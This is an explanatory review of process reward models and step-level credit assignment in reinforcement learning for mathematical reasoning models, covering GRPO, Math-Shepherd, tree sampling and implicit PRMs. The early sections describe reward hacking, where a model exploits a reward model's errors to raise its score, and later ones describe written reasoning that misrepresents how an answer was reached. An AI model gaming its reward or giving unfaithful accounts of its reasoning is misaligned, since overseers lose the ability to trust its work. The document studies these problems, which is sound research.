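# Step-by-step rewards for training reasoning models when only the final answer can be checked

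## What does a reward for steps add to a reward for the right answer?

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out their working and then giving an answer. Developers improve this reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the result, either by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports substantial gains from it in mathematics and code.

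A program called the verifier checks the final answer and returns an outcome reward, a number (usually 1 or 0) that depends only on whether that answer is correct. A process reward instead scores the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole, separately from the answer. A step is any segment of the written reasoning that receives its own score, and where it ends is a matter of convention. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every line break, while other researchers divide the reasoning at sentences or at specially marked thoughts.

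Verifiers cannot check a line of ordinary-language reasoning the way they check a number, so researchers usually train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step given the problem and the earlier steps. These scores are predictions, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that PRMs make step rewards opaque and open to gaming, the same problems that answer checking had removed from outcome rewards.

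### One number for a whole solution

Much of the research, most of it on small open models and mathematics, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how well a solution ought to do. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem (each sample is a rollout), scores them all, and compares each with the group. The result is the solution's advantage:

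advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the solution more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the solution receives the same advantage. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as broadcasting. In a correct 400-token solution, the decisive inference, a slip in the algebra and the word "therefore" all receive the same advantage.

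In this example, a PRM has scored the steps in a group of four solutions to one problem. The process score below is a single number for each solution, such as the average of its step scores.

| Solution | Final answer | Outcome reward | Process score | Advantage from outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 0.9 | +1 |
| B | right | 1 | 0.3 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |

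The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages come out at exactly plus and minus one. (This is the population standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside it would give 0.87 and change no sign.)

The outcome reward treats the two right solutions, A and B, the same, although the PRM rates A's working far above B's. It also treats the two wrong solutions the same, although C may be a good attempt with one late slip and D looks poor throughout. Process scores can distinguish the solutions within each pair, but they cannot simply replace the outcome reward, because C scores higher than B despite being wrong.

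Broadcasting one advantage to every step in a solution gives some steps the wrong sign. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A language model split the solutions into small steps and marked each one right or wrong without access to the final result. In solutions with a right answer, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but still earned a positive advantage, while in solutions with a wrong answer, 51.5% of the steps were right but still earned a negative one.

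Punishing good steps is the more common fault, but it may be less harmful than rewarding bad ones. A sound step in a failed solution will also appear in successful ones, and more often there if it helps, so over enough samples the updates should favour it on balance. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the problem with broadcasting as variance, which makes learning noisy. When they shifted the advantage toward the tokens with most influence on the answer, keeping the total fixed, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3 to 53.7; random weights gave 51.1. But under their scheme the advantage still has the same sign for every token in a solution, so an influential error in solution B would be rewarded more than before. More sampling would not fix this if the error regularly precedes a right answer, because the extra samples would reward it too.

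The other gap appears when all four solutions in a group are right or all four are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. With a chance p of success on each attempt and a group of size G, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 problems with available solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of four would give no signal on 59% of them, and groups of eight on 44%. Another 64 attempts would still leave some problems without a signal, since the model had solved 11.2% of them either always or never. In an actual training run with groups of eight, Yu and colleagues found that 58.77% of updates had no variation in reward, and the share grew as training went on.

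Simpler methods than step rewards can close part of this gap. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters answered only 0.08% of grade-school problems correctly under one prompt, so a group of eight answers had a 0.994 probability of being all wrong. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which keeps each batch full but wastes the computing time spent on the discarded solutions. Process scores could make use of those solutions, because even in such groups the quality of the working can differ, though it is less clear that the best-argued answer should be rewarded when all of them are wrong.

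### Why right answers reward bad reasoning

Ye and colleagues show a model's solution to a puzzle about four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit. The task is to find the counterfeit in as few weighings as possible on a balance. The model first weighs the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so its deductions from the result are unsupported. It still correctly concludes that the minimum is two weighings, and the verifier gives the solution full reward. This is a flawed correct solution, meaning one with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step.

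The same authors give a short calculation of how much such solutions contribute. Let a be the share of a model's solutions with valid reasoning, and let e be the chance that an invalid one reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

expected reward = a + e(1 − a)

Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer (a = 0.5), and a tenth of the flawed ones reach it too (e = 0.1). The expected reward is then 0.55, and one in eleven rewarded solutions is flawed. Training can increase the expected reward by raising a, which is the goal, or by raising e, which makes the model better at reaching right answers from bad reasoning. The outcome reward for a right answer is the same whether the reasoning is sound or flawed.

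Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, before any reinforcement learning. Claude, Anthropic's model, judged that 26.28% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues used this result to motivate a filter that discards such solutions, but it is in some tension with their assumption that e, the chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer, is small. To produce this figure, e would have to be about 0.24 if 40% of the model's solutions were valid, or about 0.09 if 20% were.

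The judge was another language model, and Ye and colleagues concede that such an audit cannot replace careful human judgment, particularly about unsupported jumps in reasoning. After ordinary GRPO training on outcome rewards, however, a similar audit in the same paper found flaws in only 8% of correct answers to test problems. The two audits may not have covered comparable problems, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that training on right answers can raise *a* considerably faster than *e*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, offer a reason to expect this in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They doubt that the same holds for tasks where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result.

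### What "a good step" can mean

Researchers use "good step" in at least four senses, and a score designed to measure one of them can measure another poorly.

*Step validity* is whether a step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, which a reader can judge without knowing how the solution ends. *Step value* is the chance that a given model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Ye and colleagues estimate this chance by having the model complete the solution from that step eight times and counting the successes. Value therefore depends on the model as well as the step, and a strong model may almost always succeed from a partial solution that a weak model can almost never finish correctly.

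A step's validity does not determine its value. A true but useless identity is valid, but it can lower the chance of success by starting the model down a dead end. A nonsensical step can also lead to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues reproduce a model's answer to a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and gets the correct answer of 12.

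*Grounding* matters when the task comes with a document or other evidence. A step is grounded if that evidence supports it, so a true statement from the model's memory can still be ungrounded. Judgments of steps can be unstable in this setting. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for questions that require document search, using step labels from QwQ-32B. An audit compared those labels with a frontier model's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two agreed at 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but the low agreement on them is not surprising, because the criterion was whether a passage gave "new useful information", which is not quite validity, value or grounding.

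*Causal faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A model might reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a derivation whose steps are all valid but misrepresent how it got the answer. Checking the text for errors therefore cannot establish whether it is faithful. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. The literature uses the term "faithfulness" loosely. For example, Ye and colleagues describe their audit for logical and arithmetic errors as a measure of faithfulness, but by the definitions here it measures validity.

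### Human step labels and what they cost

Early work on process rewards for language models relied on people to score the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, which was either a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and everything from the mistake onward as incorrect. The labels therefore already mixed validity with something close to value. After cleaning, the dataset held 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

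The two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its answers were right missed 23.5% of the test problems, and the same model trained to imitate human-written solutions missed 22.3%. The quality of their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one reasoning error in 19.8% of those from outcome training and 11.4% of those from imitation. These figures are noisy (the 19.8% could range from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters had to agree), but the direction fits the argument that solutions can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Using a PRM to choose among 96 sampled solutions lowered the imitation model's rate of reasoning errors in correctly answered problems to 3.5%.

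*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with about eighty times as many labels and the harder MATH dataset. Its dataset of labels, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and make progress toward the solution, so the labels again covered more than validity. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that had wrong answers.

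When the resulting PRM chose among many sampled solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a held-out set of 500. On recent science and mathematics exam questions it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. These experiments only tested how well the reward models select solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, and a PRM that picks well from a fixed pool may do worse once a model is training against its scores.

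They used a PRM in place of people because repeating the experiment with human labels would have cost too much. Labellers had to pass a screening test of 30 problems, and filtering removed about a quarter of the nearly 1.09 million labels collected. The expense also recurs. Ye and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning changes the model, so it produces solutions unfamiliar to a PRM trained in advance, and the PRM is most likely to score those solutions incorrectly.

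Uesato and colleagues had already found a hint that final answers might provide step labels more cheaply than human annotators. They trained a second reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. This prediction estimates the step's value without any human judgment of the steps. It agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels the model was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and warned that the effect might be particular to mathematics. Later researchers took up the idea of getting step labels from final answers, and by the time of *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels came mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of continuations sampled from the model itself.

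## How do sampled continuations turn final answers into step scores?

Final answers can supply step labels because a language model can continue a solution from any point. If researchers cut a solution after some step, have a model finish it several times, and find that most of the endings reach the correct final answer, the solution was probably still on course at the cut. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a full method for training PRMs without human step labels. Later researchers kept the basic estimate but changed how they sample and clean it and what they use it for.

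### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The method needs a problem with a known answer, a solution divided into steps, and a model to write the continuations, which Wang and colleagues call the completer. From the end of each step the completer writes N continuations, and the verifier checks their answers. If k of them are right, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = k ÷ N

hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, otherwise 0

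If three of eight continuations sampled from a step reach the correct answer, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. The process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict these labels from the problem and the steps so far, so it can score a new solution without further sampling.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a completer with 7 billion parameters to sample eight continuations per step. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 270,000 solutions to the harder MATH problems. They trained the PRM on hard labels, using two special tokens meaning "has potential" and "no potential". These labels reflect step value, meaning a step's potential to lead to the right answer, and the procedure does not check whether the step follows from what came before.

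The scores were still useful in training. Training Mistral-7B using proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a reward at the end of every step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added about two points on each benchmark. Both rewards came from trained models, so the experiment does not show how step scores compare with a program that checks the final answer.

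### Two ways to get a label wrong

Suppose a step contains an error, but the completer still reaches the right answer 20% of the time. At least one of eight continuations will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83, so the wrong step will usually get the hard label "correct". Now suppose a step is valid, but the remaining work is so difficult that the completer reaches the right answer only 5% of the time. All eight continuations will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66, in which case the valid step gets the label "wrong".

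Sampling more continuations makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common:

| Continuations per step | Wrong step with 20% recovery gets "correct" | Valid step with 5% success gets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.19 |

Soft labels avoid this trade-off, but eight samples make them imprecise. Three successes in eight give an estimate of 0.375 with a standard error of about 0.17, and the true chance of success could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Unlimited sampling would remove that uncertainty, but the more basic problem would remain, which is that the label measures how well one particular model does from that point rather than whether the step is valid. In the example, perfect soft labels would be 0.20 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the valid one, so the wrong step would score higher.

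Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell as they sampled more continuations, and they attributed this to wrong steps being labeled correct, as expected from the table. The labels were also much worse when the completer had not been trained on the problems being labeled.

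Agreement is lower on harder mathematics. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels on MATH solutions in PRM800K, and found that they matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger completers did not do better. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, of 0.549, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.698. One likely reason is that a more capable model more often reaches the right answer despite a bad step. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. By that standard, the method estimates the wrong quantity, and its estimates are also noisy.

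### Finding the first error with fewer samples

Labelling every step of a 15-step solution takes 120 generations if each step gets eight continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number by using a binary search to find the first mistake. They relied on an observation by Lightman and colleagues that a PRM needs labels only up to that point.

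For a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, the search first samples eight continuations from the end of step 8. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half passes and the search moves on to steps 9 to 16. If all of them fail, the error is probably in the first half, and the search splits that half in two. Four such checks isolate one step, using 32 generations instead of the 128 needed to check every step. The number of generations grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

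The full algorithm, OmegaPRM, also stores every continuation in a tree and starts new searches from the stored ones. It favours continuations that reached a wrong answer from a point where the model usually succeeds, on the theory that a PRM learns most from avoidable mistakes. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by labelling every step.

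The search is fast because it assumes that no check gives a false result. Suppose the error is at step 5 and the completer recovers from it 20% of the time. The check after step 8 then passes with probability 0.83. If it passes, the search moves to the second half and counts every step in the first half as correct, including step 5. Luo and colleagues reduced the noise by dropping problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, but they acknowledge that some noise remains and that they do not know how much it matters.

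In their headline result, Gemini Pro went from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems when the PRM weighted a vote among 64 solutions. An unweighted majority vote already reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 of the 18.4 points. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 67.6%. *MM-PRM* (2025) nonetheless describes tree search as the most effective recent strategy for producing step labels. Tree search produces labels much more efficiently, but they are still estimates of value.

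### Checking the labels with a second model

A more direct remedy is to have another model read the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, describe this approach in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They turned to it after training PRMs on a very large set of continuation labels and finding them worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on PRM800K alone.

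They then compared labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions using continuations and using a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and took human labels from PRM800K. In the first test, ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score, given here out of 100, is high only if the model does well on both flawed and sound solutions. In the second test, the model picked the best of eight solutions to each problem and was scored on whether the chosen answer was right.

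| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part (olympiad level) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Continuation labels gave the best results on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On the olympiad problems, the PRM passed only 54% of the sound solutions and located the error in only 12% of the flawed ones. The two labelling errors in the worked example would have this effect, since continuations from a valid step often fail to reach the right answer on hard problems.

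The order of the three reverses in the last column, although the differences there are small and a majority vote, at 66.2, beat all of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the best-of-eight score depends only on whether the chosen solution's final answer is right. A PRM that has learned value will do well at this, and one that marks down a solution for a flawed step, even though its answer is right, will lose points. On the 259 such solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 1.2%, while one with the same base model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

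Their fix, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only when the judge and the continuations agree on where its first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter, and a PRM trained on those did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. With roughly 1.5 million filtered solutions, the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the much larger judge's own score of 61.2. It also found the error in 56% of the solutions that had a wrong step but a correct final answer. This is a little surprising, because the judge and the continuations disagree when the completer recovers from a wrong step, so the filter removes most such cases. The PRM seems to have learned to recognize errors from cases where the completer did not recover.

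The team also tried requiring more than one success in eight continuations before calling a step correct, and results got steadily worse as they raised the threshold. In the worked example, requiring two successes lowers the chance that the wrong step passes from 0.83 to 0.50 but raises the chance that the valid step fails from 0.66 to 0.94, which may explain the decline.

Researchers disagree on whether hard or soft labels work better. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy on a small set of test steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference in raw data but a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. Filtering may explain much of the disagreement. In raw data, a soft label preserves the difference between one successful continuation and eight. But once a judge has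 confirmed that a step is valid, a soft label of 0.375 only trains the PRM to score that step too low.

Xie and colleagues tried to correct labels instead of discarding solutions. A small judge model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises or rejects the step being scored. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step, because it succeeded by undoing the step. When a general 7-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, this raised the labels' F1 score against human annotation from 0.521 to 0.685. The gains were smaller with mathematics models.

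This correction addresses wrong steps that pass, but it cannot help valid steps that fail, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the step was valid. To fix those labels, the researchers train a PRM and use it to score its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They then train again, for three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling, with only 128,000 solutions. In one example, a step treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. This step scored 88.9 out of 100 with the PRM trained on raw labels and 35.8 with the final one.

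Letting a model overrule its labels is risky if it has absorbed a consistent bias from them. Xie and colleagues justify it by arguing that little noise remains after the judge's pass, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. Their own audit weakens this argument, because about 31% of the corrected labels still disagreed with human ones in the setting closest to their training data. The method evidently worked overall, but the final PRM still flagged errors in 38% of the sound solutions in the Omni-MATH part. They did not use the PRM in reinforcement learning, so its effect on a model in training is unknown.

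### Sampling while the model trains

A PRM trained in advance goes out of date as reinforcement learning changes the model, and Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. When they used the PRM to choose among 256 solutions per problem from the improved Mistral model, the chosen answer was right for 41.1% of MATH problems, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. They suspected that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

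Sampling continuations from the current model during training solves this. If the aim is to raise the model's success rate, the right measure of a step is how much it changes that model's chance of success, whether or not the step is valid. The mismatch between a step's value and its validity matters only if the aim includes sound reasoning.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this within PPO. After each step of a training solution, the current model writes nine continuations, and the share that succeed is the estimated value of that point. The advantage of a step is the change in value across it:

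advantage of a step = value after it − value before it

If three of nine continuations sampled before a step succeed and six of nine sampled after it succeed, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33. A step that lowers the chance of success gets a negative advantage even if the solution reaches the correct answer. GRPO cannot make this distinction because it assigns one advantage to the whole solution. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them.

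These estimates are rough. Near a success rate of one half, the difference between two estimates, each from nine continuations, has a standard error of about 0.24. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so the credit for any single step may be mostly noise. But the noise has no systematic direction, so it averages out over many updates. Training worked even with one continuation per step, though it worked better with three and better still with nine.

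Standard PPO gets its values from a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested those values by comparing them with the average of 256 continuations. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though it looked well trained by the usual measure of fit. This may explain why GRPO could drop the network with so little loss in performance.

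Sampling continuations made each training iteration up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion. But because credit was assigned more accurately, the models still matched PPO's best MATH accuracy in 1.5 and 3 times less total time. VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy of all the methods in the study, including GRPO. The solutions were fairly short, however. A continuation is about half a solution long on average, so nine continuations at each of 15 steps add roughly 68 solutions' worth of text for every solution trained on. If the solution were twice as long and had twice as many steps, the extra text would quadruple.

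Tree methods make better use of that text by training on the continuations as well. In *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the model writes eight openings of up to 384 tokens, then eight continuations of each, then eight continuations of each of those, for up to 512 complete solutions. The verifier scores each complete solution. Each earlier segment gets the average score of the segments that follow it, and GRPO then compares siblings, meaning the eight segments that continue the same text. A step here is a stretch of tokens that can end in the middle of a sentence. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) applies the same averaging to diffusion language models, which fill in text over repeated passes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes TreePO, a similar method that also saves computation by processing shared openings once.

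GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate small differences between averaged scores. Sibling scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Yang and colleagues divide by μ(1 − μ) instead, where μ is the siblings' mean score, and the advantages shrink to ±0.04. They also drop groups of siblings whose scores differ by 0.1 or less. Apart from any step credit, their formula also rewards rare successes much more strongly than GRPO's. When scores are 0 or 1, a success gets an advantage of 1/μ, so if one of eight siblings succeeds, its advantage is 8, compared with about 2.6 under GRPO.

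Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with the tree averaged 35.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, 2.9 points more than with GRPO, and its answers were 18.1% shorter. The GRPO baseline sampled eight solutions per problem, while a full tree at the maximum lengths contains about 24 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from more sampling.

A tree gives no signal if its endings are all right or all wrong, as with a GRPO group. In *CATPO*, Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026) try to get a signal from the all-wrong trees. They find the earliest point from which every continuation fails, ask the model to criticise the partial solution, and add four new continuations that use the criticism. They also give more weight to trees with mixed results. On the same small model, CATPO averaged 37.5%, against 35.6% for the plain tree and 32.7% for GRPO. But it may credit flawed steps, because when a new continuation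 succeeds, the averaging also raises the score of the partial solution before it, even though the model succeeded only after seeing the criticism.

### The step credit already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO gives some step credit wherever sampled solutions begin with the same text, even though it gives every token in a solution the same advantage. The proof assumes that every token in the group counts equally in the update, as in DAPO, and that the model is updated once per batch.

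The paper's example has six solutions with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth share the same first three tokens. GRPO gives these three solutions advantages of about +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11, using the sample standard deviation as the paper does. On the shared tokens, the model is making the same choice in the same context, so the three advantages add up to −0.66. That is three times −0.22, the advantage the shared opening would get if its reward were one third, the average reward of the solutions that contain it. Math-Shepherd's soft label is also an average over sampled endings. GRPO computes this average without extra sampling, at whatever points the solutions happen to diverge.

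Sullivan and Koller also see a defect in this example. The best solution in the group begins with the shared tokens, but GRPO makes those tokens less likely, and the push is three times as large because three solutions contain them. When a common opening leads to good results, the push to make it more likely is multiplied in the same way, which discourages the model from trying anything else. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it up to that point. The opening in the example still gets −0.22, but it is counted once instead of three times.

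The multiplication may not be a defect. A policy gradient normally counts a choice as often as the model makes it, which is part of what makes the estimate unbiased. Dividing by the count introduces some bias in return for more exploration. It also doesn't change whether a step becomes more or less likely, and by the paper's own account, the correction only lessens the problem of good solutions with unlucky openings.

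The correction made a large difference in an artificial task designed to bring out the problem, in which a small model had to find the best of 16 paths when most paths with the same beginning carried a penalty. In one setting, ordinary GRPO ended up never taking the best path, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. On mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, λ-GRPO did better in 15 of 20 comparisons. The biggest improvement in average accuracy was from 48.4% with ordinary GRPO to 55.8% with λ-GRPO, but in that run ordinary GRPO had made the model worse than its 51.8% before training. One of the four averages was slightly lower with λ-GRPO, and the benchmarks are small enough that single results are uncertain by several points.

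Sullivan and Koller suggest that, because of this hidden credit, GRPO may not need to be adapted to step rewards. In their training runs, 99.8% of groups of six contained at least two solutions with a common opening. But sharing just the first word is enough to count, and once a solution has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens get only the outcome reward. The shared portion grew as training went on and the model's solutions became more alike. GRPO gives the least step credit to late steps in long, unusual solutions, which is also where extra continuations or a separately learned score could add the most.

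## How can step scores be learned from final answers without sampling from every step?

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute because a model has to write new text from every step it scores. The alternative that takes the least compute is to label every step in a solution right or wrong according to its final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) trains a PRM this way, with an extra "buffer" state for steps whose copied label looks doubtful. Many copied labels are wrong, since about half the steps in failed solutions may be sound. But a finished solution is also a sampled continuation of each step in it, so a copied label is a soft label with N = 1, and a network trained on many of them can learn to estimate step value, as the second reward model of Uesato and colleagues did.

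Other methods fix in advance how step scores combine into a score for the whole solution, and fit that combined score to the final label. The rule for combining them affects how the penalty for a wrong answer spreads over the steps. (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further and does without labels of any kind.)

### A reward in the ratio of two probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compare the probabilities that two language models assign to the same solution. The reference model stays fixed. The other model starts as a copy of it and becomes the reward model through training. The reward for a solution y is

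reward(y) = b × ln(P_trained(y) ÷ P_reference(y))

where b is a positive constant, 0.05 in their experiments. In one version of the method, the logistic function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−reward)) turns the reward into a predicted chance that the answer is right, and training fits this prediction to the verifier's labels. A right solution earns a high reward when the trained model finds it more probable than the reference model does.

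A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward splits exactly into one term per token, and adding up the terms within a step gives that step's share:

step reward = b × ln(P_trained(step | earlier text) ÷ P_reference(step | earlier text))

Training uses no step labels, so Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM. The split works for segments of any size. For example, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives one share to each action an agent takes and trains on pairs of attempts at the same task.

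The table applies the formula to a three-step solution with a wrong answer, using made-up probabilities and b = 1. It shows two possible outcomes of training, A and B.

| Step | P_reference | P_trained in A | Step reward in A | P_trained in B | Step reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.41 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
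| Whole solution | 0.008 | 0.003 | −0.98 | 0.003 | −0.98 |

The solution's label determines the total penalty but not how it is divided among the steps. Models A and B both give the solution a 27% chance of being right, so they fit the label equally well, but A puts the whole penalty on step 2, while B puts most of it on step 1 and none on step 2.

More labelled solutions narrow the choice of split. If many right solutions begin with step 1, model B will fit them badly unless it makes up the lost probability later. If every possible solution were labelled, only one split would remain, because the probabilities of complete solutions determine the probabilities of their parts. Yuan and colleagues had only eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, so in practice much of the split depends on how the network generalises from similar text.

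### What the running total estimates

Adding up the step rewards so far gives a running total for a partial solution. Yuan and colleagues prove that

running total = b × ln(average of e^(reward ÷ b) over the reference model's continuations)

In the proof, e^(reward ÷ b) equals the trained model's probability of a complete solution divided by the reference model's. The average over continuations of a partial solution weights each continuation by its probability under the reference model, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. The trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to one, so only the ratio for the partial solution remains. The only requirement is that the reference model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write.

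Yuan and colleagues conclude that the running total is an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but this is true only of the trained model's own reward, which need not match the verifier's. The formula holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the running totals are consistent with the model's scores for complete solutions, but those scores could be wrong.

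The exponential also makes the average give extra weight to the best continuations. Yuan and colleagues show that the running total lies between the average reward, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. They suggest that this could avoid the errors of both. With b = 0.05, however, the running total is close to the maximum. If the reward is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, a partial solution that the reference model completes correctly 90% of the time gets 0.99, and one that it completes correctly 5% of the time still gets 0.85. These figures leave out a constant that depends only on the problem.

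In this ideal case, as long as some chance of success remains, a step's reward is very nearly

b × ln(chance of success after the step ÷ chance of success before it)

A step that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 5% therefore loses only 0.14, while one that makes success impossible loses almost 1. The reward measures step value, but most of the penalty applies only to mistakes that rule out success. Fluency doesn't raise an invalid step's reward, because both models assign fluent text a high probability and the ratio cancels this out. The step will still earn a positive reward if solutions that contain it reach the right answer more often than others do.

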